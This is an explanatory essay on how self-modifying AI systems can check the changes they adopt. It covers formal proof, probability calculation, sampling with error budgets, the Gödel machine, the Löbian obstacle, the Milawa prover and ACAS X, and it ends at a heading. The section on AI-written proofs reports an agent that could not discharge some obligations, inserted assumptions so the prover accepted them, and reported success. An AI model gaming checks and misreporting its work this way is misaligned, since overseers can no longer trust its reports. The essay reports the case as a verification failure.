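# When statistical guarantees are enough for AI systems that modify themselves or their successors

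## Proof, probability calculation and sampling: three ways to check a program

A self-modifying AI system changes its own code, prompts or learned parameters, or helps to train its successor. Coding agents that rewrite the software around their language model already do this. Every such system needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep, and that rule depends on checking a program. Computer science has three ways to do this. Deductive verification proves that every execution covered by a mathematical model meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Probabilistic verification uses a model that includes chance to calculate or bound the probability that the specification holds. Statistical model checking estimates or tests that probability from a sample of runs, with a stated chance of error.

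A small example illustrates all three methods. A controller fills a water tank with levels 0 to 4. Level 4 is an overflow, which is the forbidden state. The controller reads the level once a minute. At 0 or 1, it opens the inlet valve and the water rises one level. At 2 or 3, it closes the valve and the water falls one level. The tank starts at level 2.

### Proof

If the valve always works as commanded, a short proof shows that the tank never overflows. From level 0 or 1, the water rises to at most 2, and from level 2 it falls to 1. A level of 2 or less is therefore always followed by another level of 2 or less. Verification engineers call a property that keeps holding in this way an invariant, and they spend much of their time finding invariants.

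A valve that sometimes sticks open needs a different theorem. If the valve fails to close at level 2, the water rises to 3, and it reaches 4 only if the valve fails again immediately afterwards. So the tank overflows only after two failures in a row. This holds for every possible pattern of failures and needs no probabilities, but it doesn't show how often two failures in a row will happen.

The engineer has to supply a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). This is easy for a tank but hard for a learned component, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. For example, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry point out how hard it is to specify the module in a self-driving car that tells people from other objects. They recommend specifying the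 whole car instead, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object.

When engineers can supply the inputs, proof works very well. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) gives the compiler CompCert as an example. A random test generator found 79 bugs in the widely used compiler GCC and 202 in its rival LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert.

Proofs have taken a lot of labour. The first correctness proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and that its main proofs run to about 165,000 lines. Adding a single feature later took about a person-year of re-verification, which is the figure that matters most for a system that keeps changing. The same difficulty is central to *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write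 verified software, where revising one implementation can invalidate proofs throughout a repository.

AI has started to bring the price down. Donaldson dates a step change in machine-written proofs to the frontier models of late 2025. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify cryptographic and network software, with 49,280 separate proof obligations, at roughly 20 to 40 times less supervision than hand verification. (The ratio comes from one comparison, six hours of supervision against a junior developer's six weeks, so it is an order of magnitude at best.)

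The prover accepted every obligation in that collection, but some of the programs were still wrong. In one, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for deriving session keys. The connection opened normally, but the first encrypted packet failed against an independent implementation. Nobody had specified the order of the fields, so no proof covered it. In another case, an agent could not discharge some obligations, so it inserted statements that made the prover assume them and reported success. Human review caught this. Even a proof of the right property without such assumptions depends on things outside it. Philipp lists an unverified compiler, the random number source and leaks through timing.

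### Calculating a probability

Now suppose the valve fails to close on one order in 500, independently each time. Starting from level 2, the tank is back at level 2 two minutes later unless the valve fails twice in a row, which has probability 1/500 × 1/500, or 1 in 250,000. An hour contains 30 such cycles, so the probability of an overflow within the hour is 1 − (1 − 1/250,000)³⁰, about 0.00012, or one hour in 8,300.

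Probabilistic model checkers do this automatically for models without such a neat pattern. As *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) explains, the tool turns a compact description into an explicit Markov model, which lists the states and the probability of each transition between them. It then solves a set of equations, which for the tank means one equation per level. The chance of overflow from a given level is the average of the chances from the possible next levels, weighted by how likely each next level is.

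The computation required grows with the number of states. Ten such tanks in one plant have 5¹⁰ combined states, nearly ten million, and twenty have about 95 trillion. Engineers call this state explosion. *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2020) points out that it is especially severe here because the tool must hold the whole state space in memory along with many numeric values. Compact encodings help, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Donaldson doubts that AI will fundamentally change this, since a language model cannot make a state space smaller.

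The main concern is an error in the model. Suppose that a valve that sticks once stays stuck. Each closing order still fails one time in 500, but now a single failure floods the tank, and the hourly risk is 5.8%, nearly 500 times the calculated figure. The calculation would not reveal this mistake. The numerical methods can also go wrong. Researchers found that a common stopping rule for solving the equations could give arbitrarily wrong answers, and have since repaired it in many settings.

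### Sampling runs

Statistical model checking runs the controller, or a simulation of it, for many simulated hours and counts overflows. The number of states hardly matters. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) requires only that the system be executable and purely probabilistic. The second condition rules out a system whose operator may override the valve at any moment with unknown probability, because there is then no distribution to draw runs from. Simulating such a system means assuming how the operator behaves, whereas a proof can cover every choice the operator might make.

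Suppose a controller's overflow rate must be under 0.001 per run. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent runs without an overflow is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.001, this falls below 5% when n reaches 2,995, so 2,995 clean runs establish the requirement at 95% confidence. In general, n clean runs put the rate below about ln(1/δ)/n, where δ is the accepted chance of error. The 95% confidence means that a controller that violates the requirement would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that this particular controller has a 95% probability of being safe. A limit ten times lower needs ten times as many runs, so very rare failures need other methods.

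The tank controller, with an overflow probability of 0.00012 per run, easily meets the requirement. It would still fail the test about 30% of the time by overflowing at least once in 2,995 runs. A test's power is the probability that it accepts something that meets the requirement, which here is about 70%.

Estimating an unknown rate takes more runs than ruling out a high one. Hoeffding's bound requires n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs to estimate the rate within ε of its true value with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 18,445 runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend the exact Clopper–Pearson interval in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. This interval is computed from the binomial distribution and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same ε and δ. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs Hoeffding's bound requires, while cutting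 δ fiftyfold, to 0.001, only about doubles it.

These numbers apply when the tester fixes n beforehand. Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough breaks the guarantee, because the apparent precision depends on the same results as the estimate. The mistake is common. Budde and colleagues found that of the ten existing tools that by default choose their own sample size for estimating probabilities, only two did so soundly.

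Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets a tester stop early. The tester first chooses an unacceptable failure rate, say 0.001, and a good one, say 0.0001. The tester also sets α, the tolerated chance of accepting an unacceptable controller, and β, the tolerated chance of rejecting a good one. After each run, the tester divides the probability of all results so far at the good rate by their probability at the unacceptable rate. The controller passes if this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and fails if it falls to β/(1 − α). Otherwise the tester draws another run.

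With α and β both at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Each clean run multiplies the ratio by 0.9999/0.999, slightly more than 1, and each overflow divides it by ten. The test therefore accepts a controller after 3,270 clean runs. One overflow adds about 2,560 runs to that, and two overflows within the first 1,800 runs lead to rejection. The test saves runs by rejecting bad controllers quickly. Wald's limits are approximate. They keep α + β within the intended 10%, but one of the two can slightly exceed 5%. The test gives no guarantee for true rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, which Legay and Delahaye call the indifference region. The tank controller's rate falls just inside this region.

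Even without bad luck, sampling can mislead if the sample is unrepresentative. Results from a simulator depend on its assumption about sticking valves, and results from real hardware hold only for conditions like those of the test. Averages can also mislead when a rare outcome dominates them. Budde and colleagues drew 500 runs from a model whose mean depended entirely on a one-in-a-thousand event, and the textbook 95% interval contained the true mean only about 39% of the time.

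A learned component that speeds up checking adds its own error. *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) analyses software that reconfigures itself while running. A regression model discards unpromising configurations, and a statistical model checker examines the rest. In this analysis, the expected errors of the predictor and checker add up and their confidence levels multiply, so two 95% confidence levels give a combined level of about 90%.

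### The loop of proposer, gate and incumbent

A self-modifying system runs a check of this sort in a loop. A proposer, which may be a person, a program or the model itself, produces a candidate, a changed version of the system. A gate tests the candidate against a requirement, often that it improve on the incumbent, the version now in use. If the candidate passes, it becomes the incumbent, and the next proposals start from it. Otherwise the incumbent stays. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework on this loop and places the evaluator, the test data and the accounting of errors in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite.

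The protected layer exists partly for a statistical reason. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) observes that most guarantees for learning systems assume that the learner controls neither its data nor its evaluator. If a system produces both, the guarantee no longer applies, even if its changes happen to be good.

The risk of a false acceptance also grows as the gate tests more unfit candidates. If it wrongly accepts an unfit candidate 5% of the time and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, over 20 unfit candidates, and above 99% over 100. Because every later proposal builds on the incumbent, one false acceptance can affect everything after it.

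An error budget solves this problem by setting a total error probability δ for the whole series and dividing it among the tests. If the number of tests K is known, each can get δ/K. For a series of unknown length, Wu and colleagues give the k-th test the level α_k = δ/(k(k+1)). Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the levels for the first K tests add up to δ(1 − 1/(K+1)), which never exceeds δ. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of ever making a false acceptance is at most δ.

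Later tests have to be stricter, and strictness costs runs and power. For the requirement of an overflow rate under 0.001, with δ = 0.05 and a gate that insists on clean runs, the figures are these:

| Test number | Allowed chance of false acceptance | Clean runs required | Chance that a controller with rate 0.00012 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 3,688 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 7,693 | 40% |
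| 100 | 0.000005 | 12,210 | 23% |

The number of runs grows slowly. The loss of statistical power is a bigger problem, but a gate can limit it by using a longer sample and allowing a few overflows.

The tests need not be independent, but each test's error probability must stay within its set level given everything that came before, even if the proposer has learned from earlier results. The simplest way to ensure this is to freeze the candidate before drawing fresh test data. Reusing one validation set is riskier. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) notes that the usual reasoning about validation depends on the set of candidates being fixed in advance, whereas a self-modifying agent can keep enlarging it.

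How much the budget matters in practice depends on the candidates. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 series of 40 rounds each, in which the system tuned a numerical integration routine. Adopting whatever looked better on eight trial tasks led to at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of the series. Neither a proper confirmation test at 5% each time nor a shared budget of 5% led to any. On noisier synthetic data, the per-test rule erred in 3.35–3.95% of series and the budget in 0.15–0.20%, and nearly all of that difference came from changes with no effect, not from harmful ones. In one of these settings, the budget also reduced the number of useful changes per series from 5.36 to 5.03 and required about a fifth more test data. The budget protects against the worst case behind the 64% above, in which every candidate is worthless and the tests err exactly as often as allowed.

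### Changing a model, a harness or a training procedure

What counts as one run depends on what the candidate changes. In the simplest case, the candidate is a frozen model, a network with fixed weights, and one run compares it with the incumbent on one fresh test example. Such runs take little compute. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and compared versions of it this way on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images, which took about half a minute on one graphics card. The first candidate gained 11.9 percentage points and passed. The next had looked 0.4 points better in development but showed no gain in the confirmation test, so the incumbent stayed.

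The software around a frozen model is easier to prove correct than the model's judgement. Donaldson and colleagues are trying to verify the programs that serve language models. These programs have a clear specification, which is to compute the next token as a known mathematical function of the weights and the preceding text. A proof that a program meets this specification would not show whether the token is a good one.

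The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model, and changing it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes agents that diagnose their own failures, patch the harness, validate the patch and deploy it. Here one run is a whole task, perhaps dozens of model calls long, and both the choice of task and the model's output vary by chance. The tasks must include some that the current harness already handles, because a patch that repairs some failures can break something else. This risk motivates the acceptance rule in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Self-Harness* (2026) uses a simpler gate based on pass rates, but acknowledges that higher-stakes changes would need a stronger one.

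A training procedure takes the most computation to test. Its result varies with the random starting weights and the order of the data, so each test run requires training a model from start to finish. A certificate for one trained model does not apply to the next model that the same procedure produces. In the image experiment, a single short training branch took about 1,400 seconds. Repeating it 25,000 times, to match the sample used in the half-minute comparison, would take more than a year on the same graphics card, and the incumbent procedure would need another 25,000 runs.

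## Self-replacement by proof: the Gödel machine and the Milawa theorem prover

A gate that requires a proof needs no test runs or error budget. If its axioms are true and its checker is sound, the hundredth change it accepts is as safe as the first. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that uses such a gate to decide when to rewrite any part of itself. Milawa is a working theorem prover that replaces its own proof checker using a much narrower gate.

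### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a program that may rewrite all of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with two programs running in parallel. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, which interacts with the outside world and may do so poorly. The other searches for proofs.

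The proof search starts from axioms. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory. Others specify the resources that computing uses, the reward attached to each input, and whatever the designer knows about how the environment responds. Others cover arithmetic, probability theory and the initial contents of memory, which include the machine's own code. A program can contain its own code by including a routine that prints the whole program. A final axiom defines the utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. Time spent searching for proofs counts against this utility.

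The searcher runs short programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying an inference rule to earlier lines or recording what the machine observes in its own memory, so no invalid step can get in. Alongside the proof, such a program writes a candidate. The search succeeds when the last line of the proof has this form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

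utility of switching to the candidate at time t > utility of continuing with the present code

The machine then checks that time t has not yet passed, waits until t, and hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the utility of continuing with the present code. Continuing means searching further, so this utility already includes any better candidate that the search might find later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal, but this is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher, and doesn't mean that the candidate is the best possible program. The same inequality protects the machine's goal, because the machine can adopt a new utility function only if doing so scores higher under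 the present one.

The proof does not have to calculate either utility exactly. If a candidate doubles the speed of one subroutine and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to install, it may be easy to prove that making the change has the higher utility without knowing how much reward the machine will receive in total.

The Gödel machine never adopts an improvement that it cannot prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and some of these may concern useful rewrites. A real machine must also pass over every rewrite whose proof is too long for its time and memory. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either where no proof exists, which is unconvincing because engineers routinely adopt improvements based on tests.

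The initial search is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber gives each proof-writing program a share of the search time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. With 64 possible instructions, a particular 20-instruction program gets 1/64²⁰ of the time, so the search takes roughly 10³⁶ times as long as running that program alone. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that replacement. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems a designer should supply in advance to make a practical machine possible.

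Nobody is known to have built a practical Gödel machine for a learned system. AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs, so finding a proof is only part of the difficulty. The larger problem is the theorem itself, that one set of weights will earn more reward than another. A neural network is finite arithmetic, so axioms can describe its weights and the chip that runs it, but its reward depends on what users ask and how the world reacts. Schmidhuber allows very broad axioms about the environment, for example that it follows some computable probability distribution. That axiom is probably true but too weak to settle which weights will earn more, and an axiom narrow enough to do so would probably be false.

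Schmidhuber points out that the machine learning literature contains many proofs about uncertain environments. But those proofs mostly concern how a learning method behaves under stated assumptions, not whether a particular trained network is better than its predecessor. Later systems with "Gödel machine" in their names mostly replace the proof with something else. Statistical versions use a test on samples, and the Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark scores.

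### The Löbian obstacle

A program that reasons by proof has trouble approving a successor that does the same, even if its axioms are perfect. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They were interested in proof because the risk of wrongly accepting a change adds up over many self-modifications, and a single such error could be catastrophic. A proof adds no such risk at each step, provided its axioms are true. This is a strong argument against a gate that tests every change at the same significance level, but a weaker one against an error budget, which also limits the total risk.

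In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the obstacle with a simple agent. The agent has a safe default action. An untrusted component, the suggester, may propose a different action with a proof, in some formal theory T, that this action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default.

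Suppose the suggested action is to install a successor with the same design, which also acts on proofs in T. To approve it, the agent must prove in T that the successor will do at least as well as its default. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor departs from its default only after finding a proof that the departure is no worse. To conclude that the departure is no worse, the agent also needs the principle that if T proves φ, then φ is true, for any statement φ the successor might act on.

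Löb's theorem says that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. A short argument derives this from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add "not φ" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ.
3. T fails to prove φ exactly when adding "not φ" to it causes no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
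4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must then be inconsistent. That means "not φ" contradicts T, so T proves φ.

The agent can therefore rely on the successor's proof of φ only where T proves φ anyway. It would have to work out the successor's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. Adding the missing principle to T for every φ would make T prove every statement, including that any action is at least as good as the default.

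Fallenstein and Soares show with an example that the difficulty is more than a technicality of formal logic. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It considers waiting, and reasons that its future self will either press the button or have found a proof that someone will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that waiting is fine. Its future self reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory escapes it only because it cannot justify relying on its future self, so it presses the button at once.

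There are ways around the obstacle, but each has a drawback. One is to give the successor a weaker theory. For example, T₀ can be standard set theory, and each Tₙ₊₁ can add to Tₙ the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in T₀ and can approve no more successors this way. Starting higher in the sequence allows more rewrites, but each successor still has a weaker theory than its parent.

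Another workaround uses an infinite series of theories in which each justifies relying on the next, so the system can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. This reliance covers only statements of the form "for every number n, this checkable condition holds". "Up to step n, the AI does not destroy the world" can be such a condition if the environment is computable, but "the button gets pressed at some point" does not fit the form. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of expected rewards can fit it if later rewards count for less and all the quantities are computable. This is the more promising route, but it needs a computable definition of expected reward, the same thing the Gödel machine lacks for a learned system.

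Using probabilities in place of proofs has not easily overcome the obstacle either. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Christiano and colleagues that takes this approach is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their methods to probabilistic environments, but they called the extension very crude and left open how a self-modifying probabilistic agent should make decisions.

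The obstacle applies to the Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares' design is essentially a Gödel machine if its default action is to keep using the same design at later steps, and they warn that the target theorem will then be very hard for the suggester to prove. Schmidhuber had correctly argued that a proof of the target theorem also covers all later self-modifications, but the obstacle makes such a proof hard to find.

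### How Milawa replaces its checker

Milawa avoids these problems because it requires much less of a successor. Davis developed it for a dissertation completed in 2009, and *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes the whole system and its verification. Its kernel, the part that must be correct, is about 2,000 lines of Lisp, or 1,700 by the 2015 paper's count. About 800 of those lines are a proof checker, which confirms that each step of a proof follows from 56 axioms and 13 rules of inference.

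A checker this small is easy to read, but it accepts only proofs with every step written out. For example, the logic has no single rule that turns "A or B" into "B or A". The proof must bring in "not A or A", which the logic always allows, and combine it with "A or B" by a rule called cut. This adds little length, but a proof may have to do it thousands of times, and other common inferences add more. Davis and Myreen could not write out the full proofs for their most powerful proof procedures, because the files became too large.

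They avoided this by letting the kernel change checkers. A command called *switch* installs a new checker, written by the user, if the current checker has already accepted a proof of this statement about it:

for every x that the new checker accepts as a proof, there is a fully written-out proof p that the original checker accepts, and p has the same conclusion as x

Davis and Myreen call this the fidelity claim. For a checker that swaps "A or B" in a single step, the proof of the claim gives the recipe above for expanding every swap into primitive steps. Nobody has to carry out the expansion once it has been proved to always work.

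The swap is one of 26 rules that the second-level checker adds. Its fidelity proof had to use only primitive steps, and early in the project Davis and Myreen seriously doubted that they could produce it. The finished proof contained 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 gigabytes. Once the second level was installed, the fidelity proof for the third could use the new rules, which made it shorter, and so on up to level 11. The checker at that level is a theorem prover that can run a whole sequence of search procedures as one proof step.

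Davis and Myreen measured the gain by proving the same theorem at every level:

| Level | What the checker adds | Proof size (million Lisp cells) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: primitive steps only | Attempt failed after using 25 GB of memory | – |
| 2 | Simple logical rules | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 4 | Groundwork for larger steps | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 31 minutes |
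| 9 | Unconditional rewriting | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | All remaining procedures | 27 | 3 minutes |

From level 2 to level 11, the proof shrinks about 300-fold and the checking time about 190-fold. The gain varies between theorems, since a new rule for rewriting doesn't help a proof that uses no rewriting.

Building Milawa's full prover from its kernel takes 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes of proof files. Myreen and Davis report in *A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover* that a standard Lisp system checks these proofs in 16 hours. This is a lot of computation for a program of modest size, but the kernel needs to do the check only when it builds the prover.

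### Why Löb's theorem does not stop Milawa

The fidelity claim is that if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then the original checker accepts some proof of φ. Both halves of the claim are about which strings of symbols each checker accepts, and a logic with basic arithmetic can reason about that without difficulty. Löb's theorem concerns a different statement, that if the logic proves φ, then φ is true. That statement passes from proof to truth, which the fidelity claim never does. When the two checkers are identical, the fidelity claim is trivial, but the logic still cannot prove the statement in Löb's theorem in general.

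Every fidelity claim in the series is also relative to the original checker. Davis's project page *Milawa* describes a chain in which checker A verifies B, B verifies C, and all of them accept only formulas that A accepts. The standard therefore stays the same from level 2 to level 11. By contrast, if a gate compares each candidate only with the incumbent, small losses can add up over many changes.

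This design limits Milawa to theorems that were already provable in principle in its original logic. Level 11 proves the theorems of level 1 faster, and proves many that level 1 could never reach in practice. Davis also built in the rule that a proved fidelity claim is a good enough reason for the kernel to switch, and people have to judge whether that rule is right.

People judging whether to trust a replacement checker need to know that the logic proves only true fidelity claims, meaning claims that every formula a checker accepts has a proof. Consistency alone is not enough. If we add to a sound logic the false axiom that the original logic is inconsistent, the result is still consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. But it proves that every formula has a proof, because everything follows from an inconsistent logic. It therefore proves the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts everything,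 and a kernel built on it would install that checker. By Löb's theorem, Milawa's logic cannot rule out such a defect in itself by proving that all its theorems are true.

Davis and Myreen proved Milawa sound from outside its own logic, using HOL4, a separate theorem prover based on higher-order logic. As Myreen and Davis note in an earlier version of *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, HOL4 could do this because Milawa's logic is considerably weaker than higher-order logic. As in the descending series of theories from T₇ to T₀, a stronger system justifies a weaker one. The HOL4 proof is needed only once, because every later level stays within Milawa's original logic.

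This leaves the question of whether HOL4 itself can be trusted, and the answers again use a stronger logic to prove a weaker one consistent. Davis and Myreen cite Harrison's work on HOL Light, a related prover. Harrison used higher-order logic with an added axiom to prove ordinary higher-order logic consistent, and used ordinary higher-order logic to prove the consistency of a version with one axiom removed.

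### The trusted base

A reliable prover needs a sound logic, source code that follows the logic, and software that runs the source code correctly. Myreen and Davis quote Harrison, who calls the step from a function inside the logic to a program that appears to match it "a glaring leap of faith". This step matters especially here because a fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, while *switch* installs a compiled program.

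Ordinary Lisp systems have tens of megabytes of source code, and nobody has verified them. Myreen and Davis therefore built their own, called Jitawa. It consists of 8,200 lines of verified x86 machine code and includes a compiler that translates each new checker while Milawa is running. Milawa takes five days to reach level 11 on Jitawa, about eight times as long as on a good unverified Lisp. Programming and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years altogether.

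The final theorem in HOL4 covers everything from the logic down to the machine code. Whatever input Milawa receives, it either stops with an error message or prints only theorems that are true in the formal semantics of its logic. A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem, so the proof leaves open whether Milawa can complete a run without one. The five-day run tested this, and Milawa finished it without an error.

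The verification found two minor bugs, but no error that could have let Milawa prove a falsehood. One bug let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. Both bugs appear in the printed text of Davis's dissertation, and careful readers of the text and the code had missed them. This is modest evidence that machine-checked proof catches bugs that review misses, even in a program that its author wrote to be obviously correct.

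The trusted base of a proof is everything that has to be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. For Milawa, Davis and Myreen list:

- HOL4 itself, along with the compiler, operating system and hardware that ran it
- the formal model of the x86 processor, which covers only some instructions and which they tested less thoroughly in its 64-bit form than in the earlier 32-bit one
- the physical processor that runs Milawa
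- the operating system, which handles input and output and keeps other programs out of Milawa's memory, and a small unverified program that starts Jitawa
- the definitions in the final theorem, such as the one that says what it means for a formula to be true

Most of these would be in the trusted base of any verified program, and people can reduce the risk by running the same proof on different machines. An error in the definitions is harder to deal with, because every machine would repeat it.

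### What a neural network would need

Milawa's method depends on an exact standard, a proof that people can build in parts, and a faithful account of how the program runs. All three are hard to get for a neural network.

Milawa's standard is its original checker, which is suitable because its purpose is to recognise valid proofs. An old neural network can also serve as an exact standard, but it makes mistakes. A proof that a new network gives the same output as the old one on every input would justify switching to a smaller or faster copy, but it would also guarantee that the copy repeats every mistake. Proving that a network has improved requires a written definition of a better answer, and nobody has managed to write one for a network that recognises pedestrians.

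Davis and Myreen kept their proofs manageable by verifying each rule separately. They proved that each rule produces a well-formed proof with the right conclusion and only valid steps. Proofs about larger rules could then use these facts without considering how the smaller rules worked. Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts all the weights together and doesn't produce parts with their own specifications. Even a little more training may change every weight, which may leave little of the old proof to reuse.

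The description of how the program runs would also have to change for a neural network. Jitawa computes with whole numbers and stops with an error when one gets too large. Neural networks use rounded arithmetic on parallel processors, where the order of additions can affect the result, so a theorem about exact arithmetic might not hold for the network as it runs.

Two arrangements avoid proving anything about the weights. In the first, the network supplies evidence with each answer, and a small verified program checks it. Davis and Myreen point out that many automated solvers already work like this, and that the solver can then be arbitrarily large and unreliable. A network that writes proofs for Milawa could be replaced every day without any check on the new network. A bad replacement would waste time, but the kernel would reject its invalid proofs. This works only for tasks whose answers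 come with checkable evidence, such as mathematics or programs with a written specification.

The second arrangement keeps the old network as a veto. Suppose a car's vision system reports either "clear" or "obstacle", and a wrong "clear" is the dangerous error. After an update, the system reports "clear" only if the old and new networks both do. So whenever the updated system reports "clear", the old system would have done the same for that image. This is a fidelity claim, and its one-line proof holds for any weights.

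The updated system is guaranteed only to make no new errors of the dangerous kind on any given image. It still makes the dangerous errors that both networks make, and it can never correct a false alarm. Each update also adds another network to run. After ten updates the car must run eleven networks, and any of them can stop it. If each raises a false alarm on 1% of clear images, independently of the others, the car will have false alarms on about 10% of clear images.

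## Aircraft collision avoidance: one system checked by all three methods

Milawa's specification concerns only strings of symbols. An aircraft collision avoidance system also depends on how pilots react and where other aircraft go, so any guarantee about it rests on assumptions about the world. Researchers have applied proof, probability calculation and sampling to one such system, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). In one version, small neural networks replace its main table, and they have become a standard test case for verifying learned components.

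The US Federal Aviation Administration created ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the system that large airliners carry. RTCA, a body that sets technical standards for aviation, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). The airliner version, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns. Both are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

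### An advice table computed from a model of encounters

The developers of ACAS X wrote a Markov decision process, a Markov model with choices, instead of rules for when to climb or turn. In each state the system picks an advisory, and its choice changes the probabilities of the next states. A state describes the relative position of the two aircraft, their speeds and the previous advisory. A near collision carries a large penalty, and each alert carries a small one to discourage needless alerts.

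A computer then works backwards from the possible outcomes and gives every advisory a in every state s a score, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) calls its Q-value:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward or penalty, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The maximum is the score of the best advisory in s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In flight, the system looks up the scores for its current state, interpolates between neighbouring entries, and issues the advisory with the highest score.

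Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 1 point for an alert. If an alert would cut the risk from 0.3% to 0.1%, the expected penalty is 3 points without the alert and 2 with it, so the system alerts. If the risk without an alert is only 0.15%, the expected penalty without one is 1.5 points, which is less than 2, so the system does not alert. The table is therefore designed to allow some risk. It is optimal only for the chosen penalties and the assumed behaviour of pilots and aircraft, and even then only approximately, because the grid introduces errors.

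### Simulated encounters and a search for likely failures

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the original evaluation, which used 1.5 million simulated encounters drawn from statistical models of air traffic. Its main result compared the number of near collisions with and without the system. A similar simulation of the neural version, with errors in sensing and control, gave a near-collision probability of about 1 in 10,000 per encounter.

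At that rate, 1.5 million runs produce about 150 near collisions, which is enough to estimate the probability to within about 16% at 95% confidence. Sampling error is therefore a smaller concern than whether the simulated encounters resemble real ones. The comparison also gives a very good score to a system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes five new ones, and more runs would not change that. Bak and Tran found encounters in which the neural version does cause a collision.

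Adaptive stress testing uses the same kind of simulator to search for failures instead of counting them. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a version for ACAS X in which a reinforcement learning program picks the seeds of the simulator's random number generators. The seeds determine the random behaviour of the sensors, pilots and aircraft. The program's reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of what just happened, and a run that ends without a near collision gets an infinite penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the run with the highest total reward is the most probable path to a near collision. For example, a path that needs three events with a probability of 10% each, or 1 in 1,000 altogether, scores higher than one that needs a single event with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

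Engineers can use this search to find the failures most worth fixing, but it does not give them an error rate, and finding no failures does not put a bound on the risk. Its best use for a gate may be to compare the candidate with the incumbent. A tester can run both on the same seeds and reward the search only for runs in which the candidate fails and the incumbent does not.

### Calculating the risk from the model

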